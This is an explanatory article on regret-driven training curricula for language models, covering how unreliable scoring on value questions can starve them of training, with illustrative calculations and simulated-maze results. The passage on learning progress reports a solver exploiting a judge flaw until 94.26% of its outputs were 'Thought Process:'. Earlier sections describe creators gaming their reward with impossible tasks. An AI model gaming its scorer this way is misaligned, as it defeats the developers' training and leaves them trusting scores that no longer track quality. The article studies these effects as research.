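# Do regret-driven training curricula neglect value questions that are hard to score, and can archives of prompts prevent it?

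## How regret can choose a language model's training prompts

A regret-driven curriculum trains a language model on prompts that an automatic procedure picks or writes, favouring those on which the model seems to have most to gain. It is used in the last stage of training, when the model has already learned to predict text and usually to imitate sample answers, and developers improve it further by reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to each prompt, each answer gets a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Most versions add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, since training on reward alone can lead the model to produce strange text that happens to score well.

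The scorer is whatever assigns the reward. A program can score arithmetic by comparing the answer with the known result, and code by running tests. For most other prompts, developers use a reward model or a judge model. A reward model is a network trained on comparisons between answers to predict which one people would prefer, while a judge model is an ordinary language model instructed to grade answers. Some methods use a written rubric, or count how many answers from the model being trained agree with each other.

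Training prompts have traditionally come from a fixed collection. In *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) object that this treats all prompts alike, although their usefulness changes as the model learns, and that learning stops once the model has mastered them. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes the same saturation in training on checkable tasks. Both papers respond by generating new prompts. This is usually set up as a game in which a creator (called a challenger, questioner or proposer in some papers) selects and writes prompts, and a solver, the model being trained, answers them. One network can play both parts, as in the coding experiments of *CompassPlay* (2026).

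In such a game, the creator can estimate a prompt's usefulness only from the scores of the solver's answers. This matters most in value domains, which are groups of prompts whose good answers depend on ethical or social judgement, such as moral dilemmas, fairness or contested politics. If the scores there are unreliable, the creator may drop these prompts, or it may fill the training set with prompts on which the scores merely fluctuate.

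### Why regret and not plain difficulty

The simplest way to train a creator is to reward it when the solver fails. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025), the creator's reward for a prompt is the negative of the solver's average score on it. A creator trained this way can earn a high reward by writing prompts that nobody could answer. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes how a creator can obfuscate a whole codebase until no solver could find the fault in it, or settle on long multiplication and lengthen the numbers until the solver fails often enough. The multiplication tasks remain solvable, but they give the solver almost no variety.

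In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) ran into impossible tasks in simulated mazes, because a maze-builder rewarded for the solver's low score had an incentive to wall off the goal. They proposed rewarding it for regret instead, which is the gap between the reward the best possible policy would get on a task and the reward the solver gets. A policy is any rule for choosing answers or actions. Regret is zero on an impossible task, because the best policy fails too, and close to zero on an easy task, because the solver already does about as well as possible. Regret is highest on tasks that are hard for the solver but that a better policy could manage, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) explains.

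The creator tries to maximise regret and the solver to minimise it. If both play as well as possible, the solver ends up with a minimax-regret policy, the one whose largest regret over all prompts is as small as it can be:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{MR}} = \arg\min_{\pi}\;\max_{x}\;\bigl[R^{*}(x) - R_{\pi}(x)\bigr]$$

Here x is a prompt, R with the subscript π is the average reward of policy π on that prompt, and R* is the average reward of the best policy for it. An example from Dennis and colleagues shows how minimax regret differs from maximizing the worst-case reward. Policy A gets a reward of 0 in each of two environments, while policy B gets 100 in the first and −1 in the second. Maximizing the worst-case reward selects A, because 0 is better than −1. Minimax regret selects B, because B's largest regret is 1, while A's is 100, the reward it misses in the first environment.

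In theory, this rule protects neglected domains. If a solver answered moral dilemmas badly and everything else well, its regret would be largest on moral dilemmas, so a regret-maximising creator would choose them. Dennis and colleagues also prove that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret will choose a policy that does so. The proof requires that rewards fall into two classes, success and failure, with a wider gap between the classes than the spread within either. A maze with a goal to reach can easily meet that condition, but a scale that gives thoughtful and careless moral advice nearly the same score does not.

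Computing regret requires the best policy, which training is trying to find, so, as *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) notes, working methods use computable approximations, or regret estimates. Dennis and colleagues trained a second agent beside the first and subtracted the first agent's average result from the second agent's best. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, which for pass-or-fail tasks is p(1 − p), where p is the solver's success rate. Learnability is highest at p = 0.5 and zero where the solver always or never succeeds. *CompassPlay* describes a common compromise, a reward of one minus the success rate that applies only where some attempts succeed and some fail. For questions without a single correct answer, *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) rewards the creator for low average scores from a judge, then trains the solver on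 the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. Errors in the scores carry over into all of these estimates.

### One round of eva

*Reward-Guided Prompt Evolving in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Ye et al., 2025) extended regret estimates to general chatbot prompts. Its method, eva, raised a model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 demanding user prompts, from 51.6% to 60.1%. In eva's main version, the creator starts from 10,000 mostly human-written prompts and builds a new prompt set after each full pass of training.

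The solver writes six answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The regret estimate is the best score minus the worst. The creator then draws a sample a quarter the size of the set, choosing prompts with probability proportional to their regret estimates, and a language model rewrites each sampled prompt four times. Some rewriting instructions deepen the prompt, for example by adding a constraint or requiring more reasoning steps, while others ask for a new prompt inspired by the old one. The next training set is the same size as the last, with 80% drawn uniformly at random from the rewritten prompts and 20% from the originals. The solver answers the new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the solver trains on them by direct preference optimisation, which makes the best-scoring answer to each prompt more likely relative to the worst-scoring one.

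Two invented prompts illustrate a round. One asks for a function that returns the second-largest number in a list. Three of the solver's six answers work, and the other three fail when the largest number occurs twice. The other prompt asks, "My father has early dementia and insists on driving. Should I hide his keys?" The six answers range from careful advice about assessments, alternatives and the father's dignity to a flat instruction to hide the keys. But all are fluent and polite, and the reward model gives them nearly the same score. In this example, scores run from 0 to 1 and the average gap across the whole set is 0.30.

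| Prompt | Scores of the six answers | Best minus worst | Average number of times drawn in 2,500 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.50, 0.41, 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Ethical | 0.76, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73, 0.72, 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The coding prompt is ten times as likely as the driving question to be chosen as the parent of new prompts. Its descendants might require a single pass through the list or the k-th largest number. If the driving question is drawn instead, a rewriter might add a sister who depends on the father for lifts to work.

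Now suppose that 500 of the 10,000 prompts are ethical ones with the same small gap. They make up 5% of the set but get only 1% of the regret-weighted draws. If their rewrites stay on ethical subjects, the next set holds about 180 ethical prompts, or 1.8%. About 80 of these are rewrites, and the other 100 are unrewritten prompts from the 20% that the creator draws without regard to regret. The rewrites may not stay on ethical subjects, because one of the templates that Ye and colleagues supply moves a prompt's idea to a completely different topic.

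This counts as neglect in the invented case because a thoughtful reader could tell the six answers apart and the scorer could not. If all six had been about equally good, with little room for improvement, the small gap would be correct and the creator would be right to choose other prompts. An erratic scorer would cause the opposite error. If it gave the same six answers more or less random scores from 0.35 to 0.95, the creator would draw the driving question as often as the coding question, and the solver would learn to prefer an answer that had scored well by luck. Even with a perfect scorer, the estimate is limited because it uses the best of six answers in place of the best possible answer. If none of the six considers what the father wants, the gap between them does not reflect that omission.

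Ye and colleagues treat the scorer as an oracle that stays fixed through training. They acknowledge that rewritten prompts may fall outside the range where a reward model is reliable, and they list this as one possible reason eva's gains shrink over successive rounds.

The paper also describes an online version, which renews its prompts continually. From each batch of eight prompts, it takes the four with the highest estimated regret, calculated here as the best score minus the average, and adds four rewrites of each to a store of 3,200 prompts. Half of each later batch comes from the store and half from the human prompts. When the human prompts run out, training continues on the store alone, so low-scoring domains lose the protection of an untouched share of original prompts.

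### Why value questions are hard to score

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) scores both mathematics and moral reasoning within one training pipeline. In mathematics, a program compares the answer symbolically with the known solution and gives +2.5 for a match and −1.0 otherwise. In moral reasoning, a judge model is given the situation, a set of criteria and the answer, and the reward depends on how strongly it favours "yes, this meets the criteria". A confident yes earns +2.5, a detected violation −1.0, and anything in between −0.5. Both scales are coarse, but the levels in mathematics correspond to right and wrong. In moral reasoning, an adequate answer and an excellent one can both earn +2.5, in which case the difference in quality adds nothing to a regret estimate.

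Scorer noise is error that varies from answer to answer and is unrelated to quality. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, measured one form of it by asking 12 judge models to rate the same answers ten times each. The most consistent judges gave their own most frequent rating only 70–80% of the time, and some did so only 40–50% of the time. Noise tends to inflate a best-minus-worst estimate, because the highest score is likely to be too high and the lowest too low. Averaging repeated ratings reduces this kind of noise.

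Averaging does little to fix score compression, in which a scorer gives good and bad answers nearly the same score. In the same experiments, a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge, rating on a five-point scale, scored the answer that GPT-4 preferred strictly higher in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised the figure to 92.6%, so about 42% of the pairs were ties. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) measures compression as a slope. In ratings of writing on traits including grammar and cohesion, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points for each one-point rise in the human label. Compression also affects questions that aren't about values. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that judges from the Qwen family clustered their scores near 10 out of 10 on research-level mathematics, while two other judges used most of the scale. In mathematics, however, a program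 can often replace the judge, while no such program exists for moral advice.

People also disagree, which leaves a judge model without a clear answer to match. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) compared judge models with crowd ratings on 15,000 pairs of arguments. Where the crowd clearly favoured one argument, a small judge chose the same one 93.3% of the time and a large judge 95.0%, leaving out pairs on which a judge gave no consistent verdict. Where the crowd was nearly evenly divided, the figures fell to 55.0% and 57.1%, close to chance, and the larger model hardly helped. The crowd rated how well people argued, which is a narrower question than whether a moral judgement is right, but there is no reason to expect more agreement on the wider question.

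People can disagree about a question even when the scores for its answers are neither noisy nor close together. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews a repetition of the Moral Machine experiment, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger language models leaned the same way as the human majority, but their preferences were almost deterministic, while human responses were graded. A scorer with such preferences could give two answers stable, widely separated scores even if the public was split between them. The regret estimate would then be large, and repeating the measurement would give a similar result.

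Scores on value questions can still be useful despite these problems. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) cites evidence that irrelevant emotional context can shift models' moral judgements by more than 30%, but its own results suggest that models have substantial moral knowledge when it is elicited well. Each scorer has to be tested to find out how unreliable it is in a value domain and in which direction it errs.

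### Archives and the two questions

Several methods already try to keep a creator from repeating itself. Chu and colleagues and *G-Zero* (2026) lower the creator's reward for prompts whose wording overlaps. This discourages near-copies, but the creator could still write fifty differently worded algebra problems and no moral dilemmas without being penalized. In *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025), a person chooses the creator's topic in advance.

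An archive is a grid of categories, called cells. Each cell keeps only the best-scoring item of its kind, called its elite, so a moral dilemma can be replaced only by a higher-scoring moral dilemma. Archives come from quality-diversity methods, which search for many good solutions of different kinds instead of one best solution. *TRACED* (2025) describes an earlier system, DIVA, that uses this kind of search to maintain a varied population of training tasks in simulators.

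To test directly whether regret-driven curricula neglect value domains, experimenters could train one solver on regret-driven prompts and another on prompts drawn evenly from the same pool, labelling the prompts by domain in every round. They would compare coverage, meaning how much of the intended range of domains the prompts reach and how evenly, and the quality of the answers to value questions. People, or at least a scorer that took no part in the training, would have to judge those answers. A falling share of value prompts would not prove neglect, since the solver might have little left to learn from them. The experimenters could therefore repeat the regret-driven run with a more reliable scorer, perhaps a panel of people, for the value domains alone. If value prompts then regained their share, poor scoring would be the likely cause of the loss.

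To test whether an archive helps, researchers could compare the same regret-driven run with and without one, using equal compute and the same scorer. They should also include a run with a domain floor, which reserves a minimum share of training prompts for a domain whatever its score, because a floor is simpler and might work as well. To succeed, the archive would also have to improve the solver's answers to value questions, since it can reserve a place for moral dilemmas and still fill it with whichever dilemma drew the most erratic scores. No published study appears to have made either comparison on value domains, so the available evidence is indirect.

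## What unreliable scoring does to a regret estimate, by calculation

When a scorer is unreliable, compression in its scores makes a prompt look less useful to a regret-driven creator than it is, while noise tends to make it look more useful. A small model of how scores arise gives the size of each effect. In the same model, averaging out the noise, which is the usual fix, speeds up the loss of a domain whose scores are compressed.

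### Six scores and the gap between them

Suppose that every score has two parts:

$$\text{score} = a \times \text{quality} + \text{noise}$$

The factor a is the fraction of a real difference in quality that reaches the score. At a = 1 the whole difference gets through, and at a = 0.2 only a fifth of it does. The solver's answers to one prompt vary in quality with standard deviation t, and the noise has standard deviation s. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the standard deviation of the scores is √(a²t² + s²). The highest and lowest of six draws from a normal distribution lie 2.53 standard deviations apart on average, so eva's regret estimate, the best of six scores minus the worst, has the expected value

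$$2.53\,\sqrt{a^2t^2+s^2}$$

Quality and noise enter this formula in the same way. A wide gap can come from either.

The table works out three cases using illustrative, not measured, values of a, t and s. These values assume that the solver's answers to ethical prompts vary half as much in quality as its answers to coding prompts.

| Case | a | t | s | Share of score variance due to quality | Expected gap in score | Expected gap in quality |
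|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 96% | 2.58 | 2.49 |
| Noisy ethics | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 20% | 2.83 | 0.57 |
| Compressed ethics | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.36 | 0.90 |

The last column gives the average difference in true quality between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. It equals the gap in score multiplied by at²/(a²t² + s²), the rate at which expected quality rises with the score.

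A perfect scorer would find a gap of 1.27 on the ethical prompts. The noisy scorer more than doubles that gap, and the compressing scorer shrinks it to less than a third. Solvers often train on the pair of answers with the highest and lowest scores, and the compressing scorer's pairs are better for training because the preferred answer is truly better by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the noisy scorer's pairs. Yet the regret estimate wrongly ranks prompts scored by the compressing scorer lower, giving them an eighth of the value it gives prompts scored by the noisy one.

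Other estimates based on the spread of scores have the same problem. The best score minus the average, which online eva uses, is half as large as the best minus the worst in this model, so the ratios between domains stay the same. Chu and colleagues select tasks by the standard deviation of the judge's scores, which is also proportional to √(a²t² + s²). They justify this with a theorem that gives a lower bound on the expected improvement from a task in terms of the variance of its rewards. The argument works when the variance comes from differences between answers, but the solver can learn nothing from variance that comes from the judge scoring the same answer differently each time.

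### Several rounds of selection

This calculation starts with a pool that is half coding and half compressed ethics. In each round, the creator draws prompts in proportion to their estimated regret, and each rewrite stays in its prompt's domain and keeps that domain's typical gap. Each round then multiplies the ratio of ethics to coding by 0.36/2.58, or about 0.14. The share of ethics falls from 50% to 12%, then 2%, then 0.3%.

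Compression causes only part of that loss. With a perfect scorer, the ethical gap would still be half the coding gap, and the ethical share would fall to 33%, 20% and 11% over three rounds, because repeated weighting compounds any steady difference between domains, even a correct one. The scorer's unreliability accounts for the difference between 11% and 0.3% after the third round.

The balance would not return even after the solver had mastered coding and its coding answers no longer differed in quality (t = 0). Noise in the coding scores would still produce a gap of 2.53 × 0.2 = 0.51, which is larger than the 0.36 for ethics, so the creator would keep favoring coding prompts from which the solver had nothing left to learn. If a program scored the code without noise, the gap would fall to zero and ethics could recover, provided that the pool still held any ethical prompts.

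Drawing a fixed fraction of each new set from the original mix stops the decline. If that fraction is 20%, as in eva, the share of ethics falls to 20%, then 13%, then 12%, and settles at about 11%. The original mix directly supplies 10 percentage points of that. In a pool that starts with only 5% ethics, the share settles near 1.1%. The protection also depends on drawing from the original mix every round. If each round takes its 20% from the previous set instead, the share falls to 20%, 7%, 2% and 0.7%, and keeps falling.

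Noise changes the shares much more slowly at these values. If ethics prompts with noisy scores start with the same share as coding prompts, their share grows to 52% after one round, 57% after three and 71% after ten. The main problem is wasted training, since four-fifths of the variance in the ethics scores is noise. Doubling the noise to s = 2 would raise the ethics share to 89% in three rounds.

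A strict cut-off excludes more ethical prompts than weighted sampling, which still lets a few through by chance. Chu and colleagues keep only the tasks with the largest standard deviations. With six answers each, a compressed ethical prompt would have a larger standard deviation than a coding prompt in about one comparison in 4,000, so a rule that kept half of an evenly mixed pool would discard almost all the ethical prompts. Online eva rewrites the four highest-ranked prompts in each batch of eight. If 5% of the prompts were compressed ethical ones and the rest were coding, an ethical prompt would normally be rewritten only when the batch contained at least five of them, and about one batch in 65,000 would.

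These results rest on several simplifications:

- Real scores need not follow a normal distribution. Many judges give whole numbers on a short scale, so compression often shows up as exact ties and a regret estimate of zero.
- The gaps stay constant from round to round. In practice they change as the solver learns, and a rewriter may move a prompt into another domain.
- Errors are independent across the answers to a prompt. An error that raises all six scores equally would cancel out. An error that follows some feature of the answers, such as length, would widen the gap in a stable way and look like quality.
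- The spread of the solver's current answers stands in for regret, so the model leaves out any improvement that none of the six answers contains.

### Learnability with a judge that makes mistakes

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) gives three reasons for choosing pass-or-fail tasks by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. First, p is the chance of a good attempt to learn from and 1 − p is the room for improvement, so their product is a kind of expected improvement. Second, earlier work showed that in two simple learning settings, choosing the task with the highest p(1 − p) is the greedy optimum at every step. Third, the product is the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it measures inconsistency. All three arguments concern the true success rate, but the creator observes only how often the judge passes an answer.

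If the judge gives the wrong verdict at random with probability e, the observed learnability becomes

$$e(1-e) + (1-2e)^2\,p(1-p)$$

At an error rate of 30%, an impossible task passes 30% of the time and scores 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A task that the solver has fully mastered also scores 0.21. Scores therefore range from 0.21 to 0.25 instead of from 0 to 0.25. The order is still correct on average, but the differences are too small to detect with few attempts. With ten graded attempts per task, an impossible task would score at least as high as a half-solved one in about 40% of comparisons.

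Training on noisy verdicts is much safer than choosing prompts by them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of checking errors in reinforcement learning. They explain that random errors multiply the average training signal by J, which is one minus the sum of the rates of wrongly passed and wrongly failed answers. At 30% errors in both directions, J is 0.4, so the signal is weaker but still points in the right direction on average. In one experiment they describe, a Qwen model reached 72.02% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards on 40% of questions flipped, against 75.85% with clean rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30% flips, so this tolerance varies. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel during training but add up in a variance, so a judge can be good enough to train on and still be a poor guide to which prompts the solver should see.

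Many judges err more in one direction. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model checker that passed 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and failed 16.2% of correct ones. If those errors were random, a problem the solver never gets right would score 0.22, one it always gets right would score 0.14, and problems it gets right a third of the time would score highest. Such a judge would skew the curriculum towards tasks that are too hard.

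A very lenient judge also compresses pass-or-fail scores. Suppose it passes 95% of poor answers to moral questions and 99% of good ones. If half the solver's answers to a question are good, the question has a pass rate of 97% and a learnability of 0.03, compared with 0.25 for a coding task that the solver gets right half the time with an accurate checker.

Real errors are often not random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes this objection to studies that found noise harmless, because working checkers usually follow fixed rules and repeat their mistakes. This can help prompt selection, since a judge that makes the same mistake on every answer to a prompt passes or fails them all, and the learnability is zero. Gupta and Joshi report an intraclass correlation of 0.53 between checking failures on eight answers to the same question, although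 shared difficulty may explain part of it. With that much clustering, an impossible task under 30% errors would score about 0.10 on average, half the figure for independent errors. But errors that depend on an answer's wording would still cause some answers to a prompt to pass and others to fail, and rescoring would not expose them.

### Agreement among the solver's own answers

Some methods avoid a separate judge by counting how many of the solver's answers agree. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) samples ten answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct and gives the creator a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of answers that match it. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) uses min(p, 1 − p), which is half that reward. Both scores are highest when half the answers match the most common one.

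Both methods also filter questions by agreement among answers. Huang and colleagues train on a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the most common one. Li and colleagues give 0.3 to 0.8 as an example range for filtering the questions they store. The table applies both rules to a moral question.

| Ten answers to a moral question | s | min(s, 1 − s) | Kept at 3 to 7 matches | Kept at 0.3 to 0.8 |
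|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take the same stance | 1.0 | 0 | No | No |
| Eight take one stance, two the other | 0.8 | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Five on each side | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten essays, no two of which match | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | No |

When the solver's answers are unanimous, the question scores zero, however well or badly the solver argues for its stance. If it always recommends hiding the father's car keys, the creator gains nothing by asking again. Free-form answers have too little agreement instead. Ten thoughtful essays will almost never match exactly, so the filter discards the question. Huang and colleagues regard this as quality control, because low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed, or that the majority answer is unreliable. That is reasonable in mathematics, which they chose because its answers are objective. In ethics, the same filter would remove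 many questions because they are open-ended. *G-Zero* likewise describes majority voting as restricted to closed questions with checkable answers.

A yes-or-no dilemma on which the solver is split would get the highest score. The solver then trains towards the majority stance, and its answers become more uniform until the question scores zero and leaves the curriculum. If the solver favours one side 60% of the time, about one in six samples of ten answers will have a majority for the other side. A contested question may therefore stay in the curriculum just long enough for training to settle the solver's stance partly by chance.

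Gupta and Joshi describe a case in mathematics in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to differ from one another, so most of them don't match a wrong majority and correctly receive no reward. A dilemma with two possible stances lacks this protection, because if one stance is right and the majority takes the other, every reward is wrong.

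### Scoring the same answers more than once

Averaging k independent ratings of each answer divides the noise variance by k. In the noisy ethics case, four ratings would raise the share of variance due to quality from 20% to 50%, and nine would raise it to 69%. With nine ratings, the expected gap would fall from 2.83 to 1.52, close to the 1.27 that a perfect scorer would find.

Repeated ratings from one judge are rarely independent, however. They average out whatever changes from run to run and leave its fixed preferences in place. Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. The judges decided how pairs of sentences were logically related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent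 errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The number of independent votes to which k judges are equivalent is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi}$$

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. Kohli found φ = 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. However many similar judges one adds, the number can't exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6. More elaborate ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

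If errors in scoring ethical answers were correlated to the same degree, nine judges would raise the share of variance due to quality from 20% to 35%, and an unlimited number would raise it to only 39%. Nine independent judges would raise it to 69%. Judging how sentences relate is a different task from grading moral advice, but when the same judges compared pairs of answers, Kohli found an even lower effective number of independent judges, 2.0.

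Adding dissimilar judges to a panel helps more than adding similar ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors correlated at 0.42 on average between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Adding five open-weight judges to a panel of six leading models raised its effective size from 1.88 to 3.83 votes on a general benchmark, and from 1.96 to 3.11 on safety comparisons. In the noisy ethics case, 3.11 effective votes would bring the share due to quality to 44%.

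Averaging makes things worse for compressed ethics. It leaves *a* at 0.2 and removes the noise that made up half the variance, so the expected gap shrinks from 0.36 to 0.25, while the coding gap barely changes. From an equal start, ethics would fall to 9%, 1% and 0.1% over three rounds, faster than before.

### Subtracting an estimate of the noise

A creator could measure the noise and subtract it instead of averaging it away. Rating some answers twice gives an estimate of the noise variance, s². Subtracting this estimate from the variance of the scores leaves a²t², the part due to quality. For noisy ethics, this gives 1.25 − 1 = 0.25, the correct value.

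A variance calculated from six answers is very uncertain. Even if s² were known exactly, the corrected value would be negative for about 45% of noisy ethical prompts. The correction could work for the average over hundreds of prompts in a domain, but it is too rough to rank single prompts. It also does not account for any error that the judge repeats on every rating.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) applies a related correction to training with pass-or-fail rewards. It uses a small calibration set with known labels to estimate how often the scorer wrongly passes or fails answers, then adjusts the rewards. When the scorer is a reward model, the method first uses a threshold to convert its scores to pass or fail. On a set of programming problems, the correction raised one small model's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%.

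The same correction could improve a learnability estimate, but value domains violate its assumptions. In practice it uses one pair of error rates for all prompts. Suppose half the prompts are coding tasks scored with 5% errors and half are ethics tasks scored with 30%, so the estimated common rate is 17.5%. An impossible ethics task would then have a corrected success rate of 19% and a learnability of 0.16, when both should be zero. Separate rates for each domain would solve this, but estimating them requires answers labelled right or wrong, and people may not agree on the labels for contested questions. Gupta and Joshi also report that a correction of this kind failed when the wrong labels resembled the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied.

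### Learning progress and the noisy TV

A regret-driven creator can get stuck on value prompts with erratic scores, much as curious agents in earlier reinforcement learning research got stuck on random noise. A curious agent earns an extra reward for reaching situations that it predicts badly, which sends it towards unfamiliar parts of its environment. But if the environment contains a television showing random static, the agent can never predict the next image, so it keeps earning the reward by staying in front of the screen. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) tested this "noisy TV" problem by placing a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned to reach the goal consistently.

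Researchers distinguish uncertainty that more data would reduce from uncertainty that it would not. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) estimates the irreducible part, much as a creator might estimate scorer noise in order to subtract it. The paper traces another solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, which rewards the agent only where its prediction errors decline over time. The agent gets no reward for watching static because its prediction errors there are large but never shrink.

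Hou, An and Du (2025) develop that idea in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. One network predicts the agent's next observation. A second network learns to estimate the error the first network would have made before its latest update. The agent's reward is this earlier expected error minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. When the agent watches static, the two are equal on average, so the reward disappears. Under simplifying assumptions, including normally distributed observation noise, Hou and colleagues prove that the reward is zero exactly when the first network has learned nothing. They also show that the earlier error must be an average, because a comparison with a single earlier version can come out negative even when the network has learned something.

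A creator could use learning progress by preferring domains where the solver's average score rises after training. An impossible task with a random judge would show no progress, while its learnability would stay at 0.21. But measuring progress takes many answers. With six answers to a noisy ethical prompt before training and six after, the difference between the averages has a standard deviation of 0.65, so a real improvement of 0.1 would be too small to detect reliably. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 takes about 1,000 answers each before and after training. A creator could collect that many across a whole domain, but it would hardly be practical for each prompt.

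This remedy doesn't correct compression either. If a = 0.2, an improvement of 0.1 in quality raises the score by only 0.02, so the same real progress in a coding domain appears five times as large.

The analogy with curiosity research is also weakened because a curious agent checks its predictions against what it then observes, while the solver's progress is measured only by the scorer. If the solver learns to exploit a flaw in the scorer, its scores rise and it appears to be improving rapidly in that domain. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to pass answers containing a standard opening to a chain of reasoning. After training against it, 94.26% of the solver's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". A creator that followed learning progress would have selected more of those prompts as long as the scores were climbing.

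### Restoring a compressed signal

Correcting compression requires a scorer that registers more of the difference between answers (a larger a). Chu and colleagues observe that a frozen judge stops providing a signal once the solver has satisfied every distinction the judge can make. Their system therefore keeps training the judge on pairs of answers ranked by how they were made. The solver's answer is ranked above the creator's, because only the solver trains to answer well. An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subproblems is ranked above one written in a single attempt. Neither ranking depends on the judge's own scores, so training does not simply reinforce its existing errors. The second ranking is less reliable in ethics, where dividing a dilemma into parts may make an answer more complete without making it wiser. The judge would then learn to reward completeness.

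*G-Zero* removes the judge. Its creator writes a question and a hint, and is rewarded for how much the hint lowers the probability that the solver assigns to its own unaided answer. A large shift is supposed to mean that the question was difficult and the hint supplied something the solver lacked. The solver then trains to prefer its hinted answer to its unaided one, using only pairs from the lower half of the range of shifts. There is no scorer to add noise or compress differences, but the method assumes that the hinted answer is better, and the accompanying theorem includes a penalty for cases where it is not. On a moral question, a hint to defend the other side could also produce a large shift, whether or not the new answer is better.

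## Experiments in simulated environments

In a simulated maze, a program can check exactly whether the solver reached the goal, and sometimes what the best possible policy would have achieved. If a regret-driven creator neglects useful tasks there, poor scoring can't be the cause. Several experiments found such neglect, in some because the regret estimate was at fault, and in others even though the creator had exact regret and still stopped choosing tasks from which the solver had much to learn. Researchers call one configuration of an environment, such as one maze, a level. It corresponds to a prompt in language training.

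### From PAIRED to replayed and edited levels

In PAIRED, Dennis and colleagues estimated regret by comparing the solver with a second agent, the antagonist. The creator builds a maze by placing the starting point, the goal and then the obstacles on a grid, and both agents attempt it several times. Because the agents earn more reward for solving a maze quickly, the creator gets the highest reward from the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the solver can't. As the solver improves, the creator has to build harder mazes.

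Dennis and colleagues then tested the trained solvers on unseen, hand-designed mazes. PAIRED's solver succeeded in 40% of attempts on one hard maze and 18% on another. A solver trained by a creator that simply minimised the solver's score succeeded in 10% and 0%, and one trained on random obstacles never succeeded on either.

The regret estimate depends on the antagonist. If both agents fail on a solvable maze, the difference is zero, and the maze looks impossible. Two language models with the same blind spot on a moral question would produce the same error. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a more accurate alternative, FARR, which trains a new policy to solve each setting whose regret it needs. This takes so much computation that, on a fixed budget, estimating regret more accurately means covering fewer settings.

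Most later methods stopped training a creator and searched for useful levels instead. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random, estimates the solver's regret on each and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a buffer for repeated training. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, which makes small changes to a high-regret level, such as adding or removing a block, and keeps the new version if its estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL built complex mazes. Its solvers succeeded nearly every time on unseen test mazes, while PLR's succeeded less than 80% of the time.

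Eva rewrites high-regret prompts in much the same way that ACCEL edits levels. ACCEL relies on small edits leaving regret roughly unchanged. This is less certain for prompts, because changing one fact can turn an open dilemma into an easy question.

### What regret estimates select in practice

PLR and ACCEL usually use one of two regret estimates. Both estimates rely on the solver's value function, which predicts the reward still to come. Positive value loss averages the amounts by which an attempt went better than predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the predicted reward from the highest reward the solver has earned on the level.

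Rutherford and colleagues checked both estimates in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot uses laser range readings to steer around obstacles to a goal. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those the solver never solved to those it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo was not correlated with learnability and was slightly correlated with the success rate. Positive value loss was weakly correlated with learnability, but it varied so much that levels the solver had mastered ranked alongside levels it solved about half the time.

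The effect on the training levels was large. The table gives averages over training, with Rutherford and colleagues' own method in the last row.

| How the levels were chosen | Solver's success rate | Learnability (maximum 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 69% | 0.01 |
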